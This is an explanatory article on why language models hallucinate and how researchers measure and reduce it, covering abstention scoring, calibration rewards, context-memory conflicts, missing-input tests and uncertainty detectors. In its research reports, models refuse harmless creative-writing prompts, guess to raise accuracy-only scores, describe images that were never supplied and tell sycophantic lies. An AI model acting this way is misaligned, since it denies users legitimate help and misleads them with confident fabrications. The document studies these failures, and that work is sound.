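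Developers also choose between models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks count only right answers. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's instructions, "I don't know" could rank below an answer with factual errors.

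A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, than the newer GPT-5-mini, which abstained on half of them. The table subtracts L points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right, per 100 | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
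| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-mini (thinking) | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini scores higher with any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer. But fewer than half of the answers it gave were right, so with a penalty of 1 it would have scored better by declining every question.

The best policy under a penalty follows from the expected score. An answer earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when:

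p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold t is 50% for a penalty L of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit of t = L/(1 + L) for an abstention and no credit for a wrong answer.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the model is used. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong guess about the load limit of an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the question.

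They tried this with four leading models of early 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested each model with a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Scoring unstated, L = 0 | Scoring stated, L = 0 | Scoring unstated, L = 1 | Scoring stated, L = 1 |
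|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but helped every model under stated scoring. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

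The experiment is a little less striking than the table suggests. When the stated penalty was zero, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so the check instead had it pick the better of its two answers. Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore did not come from abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the check raised scores whether or not the question stated the rule, so penalizing errors was enough to favour the check.

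Stating the scoring rule does have a separate benefit, because it lets a cautious model give correct answers that it would otherwise withhold. In a new run of SimpleQA with the scoring unstated, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. When each question included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

All four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher.

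### Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

Developers can also build the penalty into training. Much reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable answers and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favours guessing just as accuracy scores do. Kang and colleagues (2024) trained a model with rewards of +2 for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention, and it guessed on unfamiliar questions. When they raised the reward for abstaining to 0, it abstained.

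*TruthRL* (2025) used a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This kept abstention at a meaningful level, while the usual reward quickly drove it almost to zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) made the penalty for wrong answers adjustable, suggesting 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. By the formula above, a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only when it is at least 99% likely to be right.

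A fixed reward can also teach a model to abstain too much. These methods usually sample several responses to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, every response may be either wrong or an abstention, so the abstentions always score higher. *KARL* (2026) found that its model learned about abstaining mainly from such groups, and that abstention could come to dominate its responses. It therefore adjusts the reward to an estimate of what the model knows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

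In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, with a reward of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the confidence threshold in the prompt. Twelve short training runs brought no consistent gain, but they used only 504 questions, so they are weak evidence against reinforcement learning with a larger budget. A separate selector, trained to judge whether the original model's answer was right, did better. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, it scored worse than declining every question would have.

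Most of these methods need an answer key. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, did without one by using the average log-probability that a model gives the tokens of its own answer:

s(q) = (1/m) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₘ)]

Here q is the question and t₁ to tₘ are the tokens of the answer, and each token's probability is conditioned on the question and the tokens before it. Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to say "I'm not sure" where s was lowest and to repeat their own answer elsewhere. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong answers among those it gave fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, though it answered only 38% of the questions. Training with an answer key lowered it to 14.9%, and the researchers detected no difference between the two methods in any model. The method's weakness is that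 it trains the model to repeat wrong answers that have a high probability, such as popular myths.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can answer and state how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to do this with a method called RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes its reward as:

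R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c². This is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. If the answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

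*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and that RLCR improved it. A good reward can still fail in practice, because a model learns only from the confidence values it produces during training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence tended to settle on a few values, which the models gave to right and wrong answers alike. The paper proposes reading confidence from inside the model, so that training can adjust it directly, and reports the best accuracy and calibration of the methods it compared on mathematics and code. Even a model with accurate confidence can make false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

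### Abstaining without following the threshold

A model can abstain more often without weighing its chance of being right against the stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a given threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the abstention rate (−0.8 percentage points). Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, the models barely took the threshold into account.

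Training on particular thresholds didn't fully solve the problem. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decide correctly whether to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, where it should have answered more questions than at 50%, it answered 17% instead of 31%. Asking for a reply of a few words raised its answer rate at the 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking for brevity had the same effect on it.

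The models are small, and the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold. But if a developer reports only that abstention has increased, the increase could be an effect of the wording.

### Whether reasoning training increases hallucination

Concern about reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI published its system card for o3 and o4-mini, which were trained to reason before answering. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. But o3 was also more accurate than o1, at 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. Since o1 was also a reasoning model, the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the higher hallucination rates.

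Later results are mixed. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* describes models trained with correctness rewards as systematically overconfident. However, Becker and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B after each stage of its fine-tuning and found that the share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after training on preferences between responses and 51.8% after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 to 229 out of 500, so much of the improvement came from declining to answer. On a wider range of subjects, the share of supported claims stayed between 76.6% and 78.5%.

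Reasoning while answering, as distinct from training, helped the models that Calderon and colleagues tested recall stored facts. It also lowered GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions, but not Opus 4.5's. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both reason, yet their error rates on SimpleQA were 26% and 75%. Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader on AA-Omniscience, answers about 12% of that test's questions incorrectly. The pattern of 2025 therefore does not hold generally. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helps when a model has something to recall, and that the rewards used in training determine what the model does when reasoning doesn't help it recall anything.

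### The cost of declining

Abstaining also loses some correct answers. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information a question required and rate their confidence in each item. The models answered only if their average confidence was at least 0.90. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of the total. But Şenol counts about 69% of the abstentions as lost value, because the model could have answered those questions correctly.

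That trade raises the score if L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is greater than the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. The table gives this ratio for several of the experiments above. The figure for Llama assumes that the original model answered every question.

| Source of the abstentions | Right answers lost, per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided | Pays if L is above |
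|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini left to decide, compared with being told to guess | 5.8 | 55.9 | 0.1 |
| PaLM 2-S trained with "I don't know" labels | 6.7 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with the consistency check | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own confidence | 23.7 | 38.3 | 0.6 |
| Eleven models with Şenol's prompts | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

GPT-5-mini lost few correct answers by abstaining on SimpleQA, because its extra guesses would nearly always have been wrong. Şenol's models had the right answer to most of the questions they declined, partly because TruthfulQA gave them a list of answers to choose from. Declining those questions isn't necessarily a mistake, since a user who wants only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right has to give up many that are 70% likely.

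Some refusals have no such justification. Becker and colleagues' edited model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing, where there was little risk of factual error.

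## Why an answer departs from its prompt

Developers add documents and search results to a prompt so that the model doesn't need to recall the answer. The model may still answer from its weights, add details that aren't in the documents, or describe a document that nobody supplied. It may also follow the prompt exactly and be wrong because the prompt is wrong.

### How the prompt and stored knowledge compete

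Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The prompt supports "London" and the weights support "Warsaw". Attention heads and MLP (feed-forward) sublayers all add to the same vector, so each candidate's score is roughly a sum:

logit(token) ≈ support copied from the prompt + support from stored associations + everything else

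Some attention heads copy text from the prompt, which raises the score of "London". MLP sublayers add associations learned in pre-training, which raises the score of "Warsaw". The candidate with the higher total score is the more likely next token.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites experiments that trace failures to both copying heads and MLP sublayers. Sometimes the copying heads find the right text but lose it as the model writes its answer, and sometimes the MLP sublayers add so much stored knowledge that it overrides the text. The division between copying in attention heads and stored knowledge in MLP sublayers isn't strict, because some attention heads mainly carry stored facts. Heads can also switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, according to work that Fouilhé and colleagues cite, so turning off a single head won't reliably make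 a model follow its prompt.

Fouilhé and colleagues also converted the vector at each layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In every model family they tested, the scores for the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

### Experiments that plant a false fact

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name and asked models the question the original passage answered. The models gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used passages written to support a false answer, and models followed these about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata, who compares the two studies, attributes the gap to coherence, since a passage in which only a person's name has changed still describes the original person.

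Coherence probably explains only part of the gap, since the two studies also used different models. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models they tested chose the false answer more often, but the median increase was 19 percentage points.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave six leading models of the time documents with errors of varying size, such as a drug dose altered slightly or wildly. The models replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time, but did so less often when the altered value was further from the truth.

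Most current chat models almost always follow a lone document, even when it is false. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put one false sentence before each, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Many of the questions were obscure, so in some cases the models may have had no stored answer that conflicted with the false sentence. But on the most popular third of the questions, four of the five models tested still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, followed it 72% of the time.

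The models followed the false sentence less often after they had already answered. When it came as a "new source" that disagreed with their first answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The first answer was already in the prompt, so the false sentence contradicted text there as well as what the models had learned in training.

### What shifts the balance

Models are less likely to follow a false statement in the prompt when it contradicts a familiar fact. In Jeripity Venkata's two-step test, the odds of following the false sentence fell by 31–40% with each 2.7-fold increase in the subject's Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for popular ones. University of Arizona News' *Study* describes how all seven older models it covers were also easier to mislead on obscure topics when a conversation repeated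 false statements.

Popularity doesn't predict resistance in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues found the expected pattern in 17 of their 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that a model trained on enough text stores even rare facts firmly. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that resistance is better predicted by how changeable or disputed a fact is than by its popularity, and that models resist more when the fact is changeable. Yet changeable facts are the ones that users most need documents to update. Jeripity Venkata measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry and found no such effect. But the questions in that study were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and edits to such entries seldom mean that the fact has changed.

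A claim in the prompt also has less influence when it is implausible. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied more on stored knowledge when the passage conflicting with it was less plausible.

Larger models kept to stored knowledge more often in the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, partly because they had more of it. Small Pythia models rarely contradicted a false statement about a book's author, but they also couldn't name any of the authors without the statement. Further training had no consistent effect. It reduced Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by 12.7 points on average and increased that of the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models by 20.9 points.

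The wording of the question could matter more than any of these. In the most extreme case, changing only the wording altered how often a model gave the memorized answer by at least 80 percentage points. A single percentage for how far a model "trusts its context" therefore depends heavily on the prompt researchers used. Wording may also explain why these open models gave the memorized capital 30% of the time on average, while the chat models in Jeripity Venkata's test almost never kept their own answers.

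### Context-aware decoding

A developer can strengthen the prompt's side of the competition without retraining the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without it. It then combines the two scores for each candidate token y:

adjusted logit(y) = (1 + α) × logit(y | document, question) − α × logit(y | question)

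Both runs also include the answer so far. The second term is what the model would predict from its weights alone, so subtracting it favours tokens that the document made more likely. A higher α gives the document more influence, and an α of 0 gives ordinary decoding.

In one of the paper's examples, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question is how many times it has won. LLaMA, a 2023 model with older training data, answered "Two". The logits below are invented to show how the method could correct this, and the probabilities assume that "Two" and "Three" are the only possible answers.

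| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit with the document | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Logit without the document | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary probability | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusted logit, α = 1 | 2 × 5.0 − 5.5 = 4.5 | 2 × 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5 |
| Adjusted probability | 12% | 88% |

The document raised the score of "Three" by 2.0 and lowered the score of "Two" by 0.5, but "Two" had started far enough ahead to remain the more likely answer. The adjustment counts the document's effect a second time. With these numbers, any α above 0.2 makes "Three" the more likely answer.

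When the answer in a document had been swapped for another, the method raised LLaMA-30B's rate of giving the document's answer from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also helped with instructions that conflict with a memorized phrase, such as a request to end "Better late than" with "early". FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1% on swapped answers, and its accuracy on the unaltered questions fell by three percentage points.

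Current chat models already follow a single document closely, so they probably gain less from this method than the models of 2023 did. The method also needs access to the model's logits and takes about twice as much computation. Researchers are still refining it in papers such as *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

### Details added to summaries and details left out

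A summary can depart from its document even when the document doesn't conflict with the model's stored patterns. Shi and colleagues describe an article on the death of the Irish actor Lally, known for the series *Glenroe* and *Ballykissangel*. With ordinary decoding, a model's summary called him a "Westminister actor" and gave his age as 82. The passage they print contains neither detail. Reports of a death usually include an age, so the model's stored patterns favour one at that point in the sentence, and an article that doesn't mention the age gives the model no other number to copy.

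Training can make a model more likely to depart from its prompt. The journalists' sentences that Maynez and colleagues checked often contained facts missing from the article, and a model trained to imitate such sentences gets a lower loss if it adds details too. Context-aware decoding removed both additions from the Lally summary. For LLaMA-30B, it raised an automatic score for consistency with BBC articles from 47.7 to 66.4, though many errors could remain at that score.

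Omissions are hard to notice because nothing in the summary looks wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. The scoring rule of context-aware decoding does not directly require a complete summary.

### Evidence lost in long prompts

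A model can also miss a passage because of its position among other text. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues placed the document containing the answer at different points among many others. Models of that period did best when that document was near the beginning or end of the prompt and worst when it was in the middle.

The effect of text placed between a false statement and the question depends on the text's content and the model, as well as the text's length. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted up to 1,024 tokens of such text. When it consisted of true statements about other countries' capitals, Pythia models became less likely to use the false statement as the text grew longer, possibly because each added another city that the model could copy. But 128 tokens about plant cells raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B used the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered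 the rate by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral-3 models. These opposite results are hard to explain, and a thousand tokens is only a few pages, so they are weak evidence about how current models handle a long contract or case file.

### Files and images that never arrived

Sometimes a prompt refers to a file that is missing because an upload failed or the user forgot to attach it. The model should ask for the file. An answer that describes it anyway is a hallucination when checked against the prompt, even if the description happens to be correct.

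To test whether a model will answer without the information it needs, OpenAI removed the charts from a set of chart questions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 still answered 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained GPT-5-thinking on requests with missing content and rewarded responses that acknowledged the request couldn't be completed.

The improvement did not last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the rate for GPT-5.2 was 88.8% when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% when it did not. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the format, which left no room to say that the image was missing. That does not fully explain the increase, because GPT-5.2's rate was also higher than GPT-5.1's without the strict format.

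Anthropic uses 500 prompts that refer to a missing attachment, an earlier conversation that never happened or a template field left blank. The table shows its published scores converted to failure rates. The two companies' tests use different prompts, so their figures are not comparable.

| Model | What was missing | Answered as if it were there |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Chart | 87% |
| GPT-5-thinking | Chart | 9% |
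| GPT-5.1-thinking | Chart | 34% under either format |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Chart | 88.8% (strict format), 54% (lenient) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Attachment or other reference | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Attachment or other reference | 6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Attachment or other reference | 18% |

Anthropic connects the higher rate of hallucinated inputs in Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, with its results on factual questions. The model was more inclined than earlier ones to attempt an answer. It therefore answered correctly more often when it knew the fact, but made things up when the input was missing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs. OpenAI's models also changed between versions. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was worse at asking for missing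 information in health conversations, while the *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a model that asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in models from several companies. They asked questions about images in 20 subject areas without supplying the images, and models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions common in tests of image understanding, most of the models did so 90–100% of the time. When asked to diagnose nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than normal findings. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign of the error.

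The wording of a question often suggests a likely answer. Without the images, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six widely used image tests. Their accuracy fell further when the prompt said that no image was available and told them to guess, so answering as if an image were present had raised their scores. A correct answer about an image is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

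Training can reduce the problem, but it can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. The training in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) eliminated invented answers to blank images. However, the model still answered some questions about a genuine image of the wrong patient or object, and it refused some about the right image.

### False premises in the question

A question can contain a false premise. Anthropic tests how models handle this by asking about invented concepts both directly ("Does X exist?") and indirectly ("How is X usually applied?"). A model passes only if it rejects the concept both times. If it fails only the indirect version, that shows it could have recognized the error but went along with it.

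*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, gives pass rates of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the June tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, followed by Mythos 5. Mythos Preview was ahead of both when the prompt referred to a missing attachment, so progress on one kind of faulty prompt doesn't guarantee progress on another.

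Indirect questions are probably harder because people usually ask how something works only when it exists, and the replies in pre-training text explain how it works. Fine-tuning also generally rewards models for using what the user provides, which includes any false premise in the prompt.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval helps most with facts that the model lacks. On HalluHard, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but the rate was still about 30%. OpenAI reports a rate under 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing in each of five fields, including law, tax and current news. However, it used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations rather than deliberately hard ones, and it checked for factual errors, not whether cited sources supported the claims.

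If each claim had a 1% chance of being wrong and errors were independent, an answer with 30 claims would have a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* describes a European Broadcasting Union study in which journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found problems in 45% of the answers. These included problems with sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact, so 45% isn't the share of answers with a false statement. HaystackID's *Beyond the Hype* adds that some answers presented former political leaders and superseded laws as current, and that the assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. An outdated leader's name could come from an old article or from the model's weights, and these causes need different remedies.

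Answers based on retrieved documents can still go wrong in several ways. The search may return a wrong or outdated document, and current models will usually follow it. The model may misread a good document or cite it for something it doesn't support, as GPT-5.2-thinking often did on HalluHard. The model may also rely on its stored knowledge over the text, although this now seems to be the least common problem when there is one clear document.

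Models depart from the prompt more often when a question requires combining it with other facts. Suppose a prompt says that Paris has become part of Italy and asks which country's president now represents its residents. The model has to take the new country from the prompt and the president from its weights. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that models often relied only on stored knowledge for such questions. Simple fine-tuning often failed to fix this and damaged the models' stored knowledge.

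### When the prompt is wrong

A model that always follows its documents can be no more accurate than they are. Suppose the retrieved document is right 90% of the time, and the model gives the document's answer 98% of the time and otherwise answers from memory. Its overall accuracy will be about 90%, however accurate its memory is. Retrieval then helps a model that would have answered 80% of the questions correctly without the documents, but hurts one that would have answered 95% correctly.

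Context-aware decoding increases the loss because its formula doesn't account for whether the document is true. If the document in the World Cup example had contained the wrong answer "Four", the same subtraction would have raised the probability of "Four". The adjustment suits a summary, which should report what the document contains, better than a medical question, where the user wants the right dose even if the retrieved page has a typo. Anyone who can edit a page that a model retrieves can also exploit the model's tendency to follow it.

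Ideally, a model would follow a document only when the document is more reliable than the model's own knowledge, and instructions can move models closer to this. When Jeripity Venkata's prompt told the five models to answer only from the document, they gave the document's false answer nearly every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. In other tests that Jeripity Venkata cites, GPT-5.2 was also supposed to answer from its own knowledge. It answered 89.2% of questions correctly when nothing in the prompt conflicted with that knowledge, and 33.7% when the prompt contained a plausible false passage.

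## Detecting a likely error from the model's own uncertainty

A user who asks a chatbot a question without supplying a document has nothing to compare the answer with, and checking every claim by web search is slow and expensive. A detector can instead look for signs that the model was uncertain when it produced the answer. It may use token probabilities, the agreement between several answers to the same question, the network's internal vectors, or the model's own rating of its answer. The detector turns this evidence into a score and flags answers that score above a threshold as likely errors. Researchers mostly test detectors on factuality, by comparing the flagged answers with an answer key.

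### Token probabilities

The signal that takes the least compute is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Asaria and colleagues used it to train models to abstain. In six small models, they found that it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A low probability for an answer can mean that the model is uncertain about the fact, or that the fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model assigns all its probability to Paris being the capital of France, but divides it equally between "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris is the capital" and "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording has a probability of 25%, the same as each city would have if the model divided its probability equally between four different cities. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that most tokens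 in an answer are nearly certain and a few are very uncertain. The uncertainty at those few tokens can come from competing answers or from different spellings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "paris".

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Their method has three steps:

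1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling turned on so that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A language model judges this, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group. An answer that matches no group starts a new one.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

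SE = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + …)

This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights each answer by its probability under the model and performs about as well.

The table gives a worked example with two invented sets of ten answers to "What is the capital of Canada?", a sample question from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026).

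| | Answers that agree | Answers that scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Four answers | "Ottawa" | "Toronto" |
| Three answers | "It's Ottawa" | "Montreal" |
| Two answers | "Ottawa is the capital" | "Vancouver" |
| One answer | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" | "Ottawa" |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Sizes of the groups by meaning | 10 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.85 |

The entropy over wordings is the same in both columns, so it doesn't distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that is guessing. In the first column, all ten answers form one group. Since log₂ 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. In the second column, the four groups contribute 0.529, 0.521, 0.464 and 0.332.

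In the original experiments, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, all long out of date. The grouping step also made mistakes. For example, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups because the year alone doesn't entail the full date, so it wrongly flagged the answer.

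Later researchers have changed both how answers are grouped and how they are sampled. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) let an answer belong partly to several groups, so that the result depends less on the order of comparison and on single misjudgments. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to vary the wording of their answers more, which also made wrong answers differ more in meaning. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning alone raised it to 0.803, so about a third of the gain came from the added variety.

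Scores for the same method differ widely between studies. For semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia set TriviaQA, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.71, while *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.91. Choices about sampling, grouping and grading probably account for much of this difference, so only comparisons within one study mean much. In the second study, plain token entropy did slightly better than semantic entropy on these questions, at 0.94. That study scored only the name or date that answered the question, which may remove much of the problem with wording.

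### Self-consistency checks for longer answers

Grouping whole answers by meaning doesn't work for long texts, because two correct biographies of the same person can share few sentences. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, instead checks one sentence at a time. It samples several more answers to the same prompt, then asks a language model whether each one supports the sentence. The score is roughly the share of samples that don't. If a biography names a university that appears in only one of ten other versions, that sentence gets a high score.

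Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to biographies by extracting each claim, writing questions that the claim would answer, and sampling three new answers to each question. The method found errors in GPT-4's biographies better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but the test covered only 150 claims about 21 people. It also takes a lot of computation. With two questions per claim, an answer containing 30 claims would need 180 new answers, plus all the comparisons between them.

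### Probes

Probes, the small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, can also detect errors if developers train them on answers already marked right or wrong. The simplest kind computes a probability of error from the vector h at one token in one layer:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model needs to answer only once, so a probe adds almost no computation. The policy trained on the activity of the Commit-Abstain Circuit is a similar detector.

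Probes did worse than semantic entropy in the 2024 experiments, especially on types of question they had not been trained on. Newer results are better on familiar types of question, but probes still transfer unevenly to new topics. Tong and colleagues trained three such detectors on questions about scientists and tested them on athletes, musicians and buildings, where they scored between 0.56 and 0.75. The neuron classifiers in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* also transferred poorly.

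*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more hopeful results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on, and those trained on any of five types of true and false statements also worked well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model agrees with a user but would otherwise have answered differently. A probe trained on another kind of deliberate lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it ranked most of them backwards. A probe trained on all the types together scored high on each of them. Developers should therefore train a probe on material as varied as what users will ask, because one trained only on trivia may not work elsewhere.

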